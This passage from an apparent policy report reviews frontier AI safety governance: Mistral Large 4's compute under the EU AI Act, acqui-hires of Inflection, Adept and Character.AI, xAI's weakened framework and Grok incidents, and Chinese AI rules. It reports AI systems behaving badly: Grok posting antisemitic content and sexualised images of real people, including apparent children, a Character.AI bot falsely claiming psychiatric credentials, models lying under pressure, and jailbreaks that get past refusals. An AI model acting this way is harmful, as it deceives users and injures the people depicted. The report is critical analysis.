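Large 4 would pass the threshold at any efficiency above about 20% if all the chips worked on it for the full two months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, would allow a higher total.

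The model's size provides a check on the chip-based estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). With the 49 billion active weights that Mistral announced, Large 4 would reach the 10^25 threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral does not appear to have disclosed how many tokens it used, but 34 trillion is plausible, since Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The chip-based estimate would require almost 59 trillion, well above Alibaba's figure. The true amount of training compute may therefore be closer to the threshold than that estimate suggests.

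The law also counts computing that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so Mistral's further training after the preview adds to the total. Based on the public figures, Large 4 is more likely than not above 10^25, though a slow or interrupted run could have left it below.

Going by the same figures, reaching the threshold has become cheap. The run used about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $16 million at an illustrative $3 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The startups' complaint about costs is therefore stronger today than in 2023, though less so for Mistral after its latest fundraising.

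A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. Mistral could argue that Large 4 poses no such risk because it trails the best American and Chinese models, and the drafters of the safety chapter wanted its duties to apply only at the frontier. That argument would be awkward because Mistral advertises the model's cyber skills and admits that they could make real attacks easier. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it.

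Mistral's open licence probably would not qualify for the open-source exemptions, because it limits offering the model as a service and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such restrictions. Mistral would therefore probably have to provide full documentation even if the model carried no systemic risk.

If the model does carry systemic risk and the public preview of 6 October counted as its release, Mistral needed a confirmed framework by 22 September 2026. Before publishing the weights, Mistral would also have needed to reconsider any part of its assessment that relied on blocking malicious requests on its own servers. The AI Office could check both, but it depends heavily on what developers declare. In the open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations,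 including the amount of computing used.

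## Inflection, Adept and Character.AI after big technology firms hired their teams

The AI Act and the Seoul commitments apply to companies, but the people who make a company's promises and know how to keep them can leave. In an acqui-hire, a large company hires a startup's leaders and much of its staff, and usually pays to license its technology, without buying the company. The startup keeps its name and products and still has contracts and promises to fulfil, but it loses most of the people who could fulfil them.

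A large company that buys a startup outright also takes on its debts, lawsuits and public commitments. In an acqui-hire, the company hires the startup's team instead and can leave most of those behind. Between March and August 2024, Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. All three startups had trained their own language models, but only Inflection had signed formal promises about frontier safety.

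### Inflection's promises of 2023

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 to build Pi, a chatbot for friendly, supportive conversation. The company reached a valuation of $4 billion when it was barely a year old, according to Observer's *Inflection AI's Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026).

On 21 July 2023 Inflection joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in voluntary commitments arranged by the White House. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection said that its safety team and outside experts would attack its models to find weaknesses, and that it would publish known limitations. It would also tell governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Inflection said that its founders had started the company because of safety, and it hoped that the voluntary measures would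 lead to comprehensive regulation.

In October 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Inflection responded with *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), under which its safety team was independent of the product and technical teams. A model that failed the company's internal standards could not launch, and the safety team could delay a release or scrap a feature. The team also monitored the service around the clock, with automatic alerts for apparent organised attempts to defeat the safeguards. Mental health professionals helped test how the models handled difficult conversations, and Inflection was investigating whether its models posed a biosecurity risk.

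The policy had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting training, so it would not have met the Seoul commitments. The launch standards it named covered harmful information, hate and explicit content. But it let safety staff stop a launch, a decision that Cohere's later framework leaves to the chief scientist.

Many of Inflection's other promises were for future work. The company planned a technical safety paper, more tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and safety documents with every new model. It also promised to open its rewards for reporting flaws to the public by the end of the year, and to publish research on the psychology of personal AI from 2024. Most of its staff left less than five months after it published the policy.

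### What Microsoft took and what it left

Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the contracts, and *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), its published decision, describes them with the sums and staff numbers removed:

| Agreement | What it did |
|---|---|
| Job offers | Moved almost all of Inflection's team to Microsoft, with Suleyman as chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan as its chief scientist |
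| Non-exclusive licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to others |
| Waiver | Paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring |
| Line of credit | Let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer limits on how it spent the money |
| Transition services | Had some of the former employees give Inflection technical support for a limited time |

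Microsoft paid about $650 million, largely to compensate Inflection's investors, according to the Reuters figure that Observer cites.

Inflection still owned its technology but needed help from people who now worked for Microsoft to keep it running. The CMA considered the team to be the core of any business that develops models or chatbots, because the technology soon becomes obsolete without people to improve it. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters as part of the deal.

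Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand, because it already had Copilot. It therefore hired the people who had made Inflection's safety promises without taking on the users who relied on those promises. The CMA's decision does not give the number of departing staff who worked on safety, but if almost the whole team left, few safety staff can have stayed.

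### A promise made after the team had gone

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, two months after the deal and one day after it announced a new management team. Sean White, formerly head of research and development at Mozilla, had replaced Suleyman as chief executive. Inflection therefore made the commitments under White, who already knew how few people he had to carry them out. In December 2025, METR still listed Inflection as one of six signatories without a safety framework.

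The most likely explanation is that Inflection no longer considers itself a frontier developer. White said in late 2024 that the company had stopped competing to build the next generation of models. Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes the company as focused more on practical products for businesses than on "chasing superintelligence".

By August 2026 Inflection had about 60 staff and had raised no new money since the deal. It had just returned to consumer products with Pi Journeys, a chatbot for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative. Inflection says it built the product using new approaches to memory and fine-tuning (training an existing model further) (Inflection AI, 2026). There appears to be no public sign that Inflection still trains frontier models, and a company of its size and funding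 could hardly afford to.

On a strict reading, the Seoul promises no longer cover anything Inflection makes. Similarly, the White House promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. Inflection has not visibly withdrawn either set of commitments, and its post about the White House commitments is still on its website, but the two sets now require almost nothing of the company. Inflection could still have met its commitment to publish by releasing a short document saying that it had left the frontier and what it would do if it returned.

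The parts of Inflection's 2023 policy that protect users now matter more than the rest. People confide in Pi, and Pi Journeys takes their contacts and relationships into account, so tests by mental health professionals and constant monitoring are as useful as they were then. Inflection does not appear to have said whether its independent safety team still exists or can still stop a launch.

### What the competition authorities decided

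Three European authorities considered whether Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection, and all three thought it had. None of them blocked the deal.

The CMA opened its inquiry in July 2024. Microsoft argued that employees had each chosen to accept individual job offers, and that hiring is a normal part of a free labour market. The CMA disagreed, finding that Microsoft had acquired a team with shared know-how and established projects, together with the right to use Inflection's technology, and that this combination was worth more than the same people and assets acquired separately.

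It then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi had a very small share of chatbot visits in Britain, and rivals could easily copy its features. No potential business customer that had looked at Inflection's models named a feature that made them more attractive than the alternatives.

The European Commission (2024) concluded that the deal included everything needed to transfer Inflection's market position to Microsoft. But the deal was too small for the Commission to review unless member states referred it. Seven asked for a review, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The Commission therefore took no decision.

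Germany's competition authority called Microsoft's deal with Inflection a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). The price exceeded the €400 million threshold above which German merger control can apply, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the authority to have jurisdiction. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential future business in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr.

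None of the reasons these authorities gave involved safety promises. The CMA lists safety, speed and ease of use among the qualities on which people can compare models, but its legal test was whether the deal would substantially reduce competition. Inflection's weakness counted in favour of the deal under that test, but a regulator concerned with safety might have worried that a struggling company would now have to look after Pi's users without its team.

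### Adept and Amazon

Adept was founded in 2022 to build AI agents that operate ordinary software for office workers. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, its other remaining founders and, according to press reports, most of its staff. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, models and some of its data. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money for models.

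Adept had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so it had no formal frontier safety commitments for Amazon to inherit. Luan's team continued its work at Amazon and in March 2025 released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser. The team's new models came under the safety framework Amazon had published in February 2025.

A small group stayed at Adept under a new chief executive, Zach Brock, to sell agents to businesses. The company has received little public attention since, and there is no sign that it trained another frontier model. Its earlier open-weight models are still in circulation. Adept released one of them, Fuyu-8B, in October 2023 with a warning that it had added nothing to control undesirable outputs and was leaving that work to users. A developer with no team cannot easily issue a corrected version, even for users who would install one.

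### Character.AI, Google and the lawsuits

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create chatbots based on celebrities or fictional characters and hold long conversations with them. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, as Forristal recounts in *The AI graveyard*.

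Character.AI then largely stopped building its own language models. By August 2025 it relied heavily on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, and its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had abandoned the founders' goal of artificial general intelligence, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. The company had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments either. Its main responsibility was to its users, who included many teenagers, since it marketed the app as safe for people aged 13 and over.

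One teenage user, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at the age of 14. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, as well as Google and Alphabet, which owns Google. She alleged that when he expressed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, Character.AI neither told her nor offered him help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Families in other states also sued. Google said that it was a separate company and had played no part in designing or managing the app.

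A judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free-speech grounds, and Google had to answer the claims even though it had never bought Character.AI. In early 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, so no court decided whether either was liable.

After the first lawsuits, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued in May because a chatbot had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

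Setzer died in February 2024, when the founders still ran Character.AI, and their successors introduced the strictest protection for minors. This suggests that the app was not dangerous simply because the founders left. The lawsuits are a more likely cause of the new protection than the Google deal. However, losing the founders may have made it harder for the company to earn enough to pay for safety work.

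### Disney's hiring and the sale of the app

In 2026 Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, including Anand, and agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Disney expects to pay the 66 people $180 million over three years, an average of about $2.7 million each, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Character.AI, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

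Disney thus valued the people at nine times as much as the licence, and that money goes to them, not to the company. This matters to anyone with a claim against Character.AI, because a bankrupt company can pay only from its own assets. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported that the company hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the lawsuits and investigations against it at once.

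Officials from 41 states objected that Disney's hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge allowed the sale but did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. A court can still consider the releases separately.

On 2 December 2026 Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, as the buyer of its app, brand and AI models. Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sale still needed a judge's approval.

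Excluding minors' data is a real safeguard, since people tell these chatbots very private things, but 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for more. A draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions they had set on user data, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. But the owner is too new to have a record that would show whether it keeps that commitment, and most of the staff who ran the safeguards now work for Disney.

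### Stronger policies and weaker owners

A startup can also find a new owner quickly. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that had begun to train its own models, and reportedly paid $2.4 billion for the people and a licence. Within days Cognition, another coding startup, agreed to buy the rest of the company. The five deals compare as follows:

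| Deal | Hiring company's safety framework at the time | Startup's signed frontier promises | Who is responsible for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | None until February 2025 | White House; Seoul after the deal | Inflection |
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | None until February 2025 | None | Adept |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | Published in May 2024 | None | Character.AI |
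| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | In force | None | Cognition |
| Disney and Character.AI, 2026 | None; not a frontier developer | None | Smirks and Pangs, if the court approves |

One view is that such deals improve safety by moving skilled people from startups with thin policies to companies with better ones. Inflection never published a framework, while Microsoft eventually published one of the most complete. That framework covers the models Suleyman's division now trains, such as MAI-Thinking-1. The argument is strongest for severe risks, because these come mainly from the most capable models, which Inflection, Adept and Character.AI no longer build.

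Microsoft and Amazon had no published safety framework when they hired these teams, so the staff did not move to stronger written policies. The hired researchers also get far more computing power, which helps them build more capable and potentially more dangerous models. No hiring company appears to have publicly adopted any of the startup's promises. Inflection's researchers, for example, came under Microsoft's rules, and Inflection's promise of an independent safety team did not carry over to Microsoft.

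Critics of acqui-hires say that they leave products without owners. Pi and Character.AI always had owners, but those owners had lost much of their staff, and Character.AI's was running out of money. This is a greater concern for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. A chatbot built on a two-year-old model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it can still mishandle a conversation with a suicidal teenager.

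The deals probably made severe harm from these teams' later models somewhat less likely once Microsoft and Amazon had published safety frameworks. The deals probably also left the startups' existing users with less protection than an outright purchase could have given them. The evidence for this is limited, because Character.AI tightened its rules after the Google deal and outsiders can see little of Inflection's safety work since 2024.

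A hiring company could reduce the harm to users at little cost. Microsoft agreed to lend engineers to Inflection for a transition period, and a similar agreement could keep safety staff working on the old product until the startup had replaced them.

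## xAI's framework, model cards and safety incidents

Inflection and Character.AI lost the staff who could carry out their commitments. xAI, by contrast, was well funded and stayed independent until SpaceX bought it in 2026. Its safety framework set numerical limits on test scores, which most other frameworks lack, but the company had removed the numbers by June 2026.

### From the draft to the final version

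xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development". In a data disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) says it began training Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft applied to neither.

Most developers treat a high score on a dangerous-capability test as a signal to add safeguards. xAI proposed using the scores to check whether its safeguards worked. In a copy dated 20 February, xAI (2025) called safeguards "adequate only if" Grok stayed within the limits, and gave these examples:

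| Test | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory virology) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best model |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
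| Cybench (security competitions) | 30% | 35% for the best model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous knowledge of hacking) | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

Every limit is lower than the score beside it, so to pass, a capable Grok would have had to refuse many of the questions or never have learned the answers. These limits would have been strict, but xAI wrote each one as "X%" and left the real figures for a later version.

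It promised that version within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May that the date had passed without one, and the company finally published it on 20 August. The new document, the *Risk Management Framework* by xAI (2025), kept most of the tests but dropped all six limits. Two others replaced them:

- Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
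- Grok must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

xAI restricts questions about steps that an attacker must complete, such as getting around controls on laboratory supplies or growing a pathogen. It chose the steps with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, and built filters to block conversations about them. This design is sensible because blocking one essential step can stop a whole plan.

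xAI weakened other promises. In the draft, it said it would immediately notify the police of an imminent threat and shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the August version, it said only that it "may" take these steps. xAI kept both numerical limits in the December 2025 version and adapted the document to California's new law.

xAI rewrote the framework in June 2026 to follow the EU's Code of Practice (xAI, 2026). It now covers all four of the Code's main risks, including harmful manipulation, and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. It no longer includes the 1-in-20 and 1-in-2 limits. xAI refers to "risk tiers" for each risk but doesn't publish them.

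### What a score above the limit requires

In December 2025, xAI's framework made answering fewer than 5% of restricted questions a condition of deployment. In the same document, xAI allowed itself to balance "various factors" and accepted that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. On a plain reading, the 5% condition would have barred the release of a model that answered 12 of 200 restricted questions, or 6%. But the framework didn't specify who would decide whether to release such a model, or require xAI to retrain it, delay its release or tell anyone about the score.

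Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticized xAI because they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding.

xAI had already shown how this could work in practice. In late August 2025 it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate above the MASK limit, on the grounds that the model was for programming. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site AI Lab Watch, pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit had no exception for particular uses. He also noted that xAI had not said whether it met the 1-in-20 limit.

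Stein-Perlman considered both limits nearly meaningless even when a model met them. In the same essay he argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies in 49% of cases would pass, and an honest model might still be dangerous if it took harmful actions on its own. The 1-in-20 limit is more relevant to the danger it addresses, but it measures answers to single questions, and an attacker can reword a question and ask again. If a model answered 4% of restricted questions and each rewording were an independent attempt, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in 25 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration.

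The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its reviewers did not assess the rewritten framework. METR had found no condition for halting development in the earlier version, but xAI now says it will proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Without published tiers, however, nobody outside the company can tell when a model has exceeded them.

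### When the model cards appeared

Musk unveiled Grok 4 in a late-night livestream on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing documents. The company published a card on the same day as its final framework, six weeks after the launch. Later cards followed an uneven pattern:

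| Model | Release | Model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days from the beta |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

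When a model card is late, customers and researchers have to judge the model without it while interest is greatest. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) finally described the company's tests for misuse, dishonesty and dangerous knowledge. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI had apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) only in late August. If so, the public had used Grok 4 for weeks without those instructions.

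Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. On its product page, *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. The warning is more credible because Microsoft had little commercial reason to discourage sales.

xAI was more positive about the next model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) it judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low, although it claimed only that its measures against abuse could curtail "a majority of the risk".

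### What the Grok 4.6 card reports and omits

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is much fuller on safety than an open-weight startup's usual release notes. These are some of the results:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Refused dangerous chemistry requests | 96.7% | 100% |
| Complied with standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
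| Complied with StrongREJECT questions | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Complied with text requests in the child-safety test | 0% | 0% |
| Lied under pressure (corrected MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |

The company also reports that Grok 4.6 refused no harmless hacking requests and complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use ones, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company wrote this test itself, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat it. The card also includes results that got worse, such as those on StrongREJECT, one of the test sets that Mistral drew on.

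SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and concludes that the model would give trained people only limited help. Outsiders cannot check whether the scores are below the thresholds, because the current framework gives no figures for them. Without safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The framework's draft gave 15% as an example limit, but that limit was meant to test the safeguards, and the two versions of the test may differ.

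The new card has no section on harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers in xAI's framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, does include tests for it. In the framework, xAI also promises to test AI agents for loss of control in controlled environments, but the behaviour section of the new card covers only honesty and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Unnamed outside evaluators tested an unrestricted version of the model for cyber ability. xAI does not explain in the card how it weighed these results before releasing the model.

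The institute's reviewers had complained that xAI had no data on whether its models could speed up AI development. SpaceXAI now reports that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own service run faster. It tested 297 ideas and submitted seven changes, three of which the company now uses. The company presents this as a selling point and sets no level at which this ability would require extra safeguards.

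In a post about biology, SpaceXAI also defends its reluctance to refuse requests. It argues that refusing routine scientific work can slow the detection of outbreaks, and it considers this risk as serious as helping an attacker. The two risks are unlikely to be equal for the most dangerous requests. A refusal can harm research, but a scientist can often find the information elsewhere, while a successful biological attack could kill many people.

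Grok 4.7 followed about six weeks later and appears to have no public model card. Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) reported the company's claim that the model blocked 96.7% of malicious requests on a newer version of its hacking test.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok also runs as an account on X, the social network that xAI acquired in March 2025, and replies in public when users mention it. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the account around the clock.

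Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from writing text replies. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, also resigned that week (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4*, 2025).

xAI apologised on 12 July. It said that an update had been active for about 16 hours and had made Grok copy the views of X users, including extremist ones. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people who were politically correct. The company removed them, changed the surrounding software and published a new prompt. It said that the underlying language model had not caused the problem.

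That explanation is plausible, since a few lines of instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. But it also means that xAI changed the product without adequate testing, after promising a review process in May. Neither of the limits xAI adopted in August would have caught the failure, because they measure dangerous knowledge and lying, not whether Grok spreads hatred to millions of people.

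### Sexualised images of real people

In May 2025 Dataconomy reported that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. The problem grew sharply in late December, after X made it easier to edit images with Grok. People could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group wasn't a neutral observer, because X had sued it in 2023 over earlier research. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have produced about 2,300 sexualised images that appeared to show children.

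Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it could sometimes behave unexpectedly when users attacked it with clever prompts. On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later X said it had blocked everyone from using Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in later tests, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

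Governments responded within days:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok, then restored access within weeks |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, and demanded two days later that xAI stop |
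| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices |

New Mexico later sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on those claims yet.

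Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in January by a group that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". It cited weak age checks and content moderation failures. Apple's App Store listed the Grok app as suitable from age 13.

xAI's model cards gave little warning of all this. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the company described input filters against requests for child sexual abuse material. The tests in that card concerned the language model, while users made the pictures with Grok's image tools. The 0% in the Grok 4.6 card has the same limitation, because that model produces only text.

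### Safety staff, ownership and the fall to an F

CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had led work on product safety, safety training and model behaviour had left xAI in the weeks before the scandal. The next month, former employees told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company and that Musk regarded safety as censorship. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, not the job of a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research.

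xAI says that it assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, but it does not name them or describe their power to overrule product managers. Even if a company spreads responsibility for safety across its teams, someone must be able to stop a release. xAI also says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI could have provided some in the institute's survey but did not answer it.

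xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which required its directors to consider a public benefit as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, days before it signed the Seoul commitments. The change came before all of xAI's frameworks and the incidents described here, and there is no sign that the earlier status had restrained the company.

SpaceX went public in June 2026, four months after it bought xAI. Grok 4.5 was the first model it released as a listed company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Shareholders can now sue if the company misleads them about serious risks. They also expect growth, so it's unclear whether the listing will make Grok safer.

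xAI's grade in the institute's index fell from D in winter 2025 to F in summer 2026, and its rank from fourth to seventh of nine companies. It scored 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Its framework earned a D, slightly better than the grades for Z.ai and Alibaba, but it received an F for current harms, governance and its plans for existential safety. The institute had added an indicator for major safety incidents to this edition, which probably hurt xAI. The lower grade may therefore partly reflect a change in what the reviewers measured, though the image scandal was also new.

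### Size, speed, product choices or leadership

xAI's size does little to explain its safety practices. The company may have had few safety staff, but it could afford to hire more, and a written rule about who can stop a release costs almost nothing.

xAI's speed explains its late documents better than it explains the image scandal. The company began in March 2023, reached the frontier in just over two years, and launched Grok 4 before finishing the framework or the model card. The image scandal, however, came months after the reports of May 2025, so the company had time to act.

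The incidents resulted more from the product. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots mostly answer people in private, so a bad answer usually reaches one person. Grok replies publicly on a social network that xAI controls, learns from posts there, and could post an altered photograph beneath the original. xAI's August and December 2025 frameworks described this exposure as a benefit because public scrutiny helps the company find risks quickly. Public scrutiny does help, but only after Grok has published the harmful reply or image.

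xAI's leadership shaped those choices. Musk wanted a chatbot less cautious than its rivals, and the July 2025 instructions put that preference into practice. How far he overruled staff in particular cases is less clear, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous former employees and from lawsuits whose claims haven't been tested in court.

The recent models make it harder to blame the company's safety record on leadership alone, because its practices seem to have improved under the same owner. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 and 4.6 for programmers and businesses and planned to bring them to X later. It published a model card for each within a week of launch, and the Grok 4.6 card reports high refusal rates. By then California's law was in force and the EU was about to begin enforcing its own, or had just begun. Legal pressure and demanding customers may therefore have led to improvements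 that the company's Seoul promise had not.

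## Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

xAI published more about its models once laws in California and the EU required it. Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have worked under binding AI rules in China since 2023, yet none of them appears to have published a safety framework. One reason is that Chinese law makes a developer satisfy a regulator before a public launch but doesn't make it publish the results.

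### What Chinese rules cover

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A provider must register its model with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

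A national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into specific tests. DeepSeek helped to draft it, according to the Future of Life Institute, which notes that it does not mention frontier risks. Other documents do, but they have less force:

| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Political content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights |
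| Basic security standard, 2025 | Recommended | 31 risks, mostly of the same kinds |
| Incident reporting measures, 2025 | Binding | Serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampered models |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2026 | Guidance | Many risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
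| Industry commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Testing before and after release, and misuse in "frontier fields" |

The binding rules therefore deal mainly with political content and harm to consumers. Under the criteria in the Interim Measures, a model could pass its assessment without anyone testing whether it would help a novice grow a pathogen. The governance framework addresses severe risks, and its September 2026 version warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

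The political rules may have measurably affected the models. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

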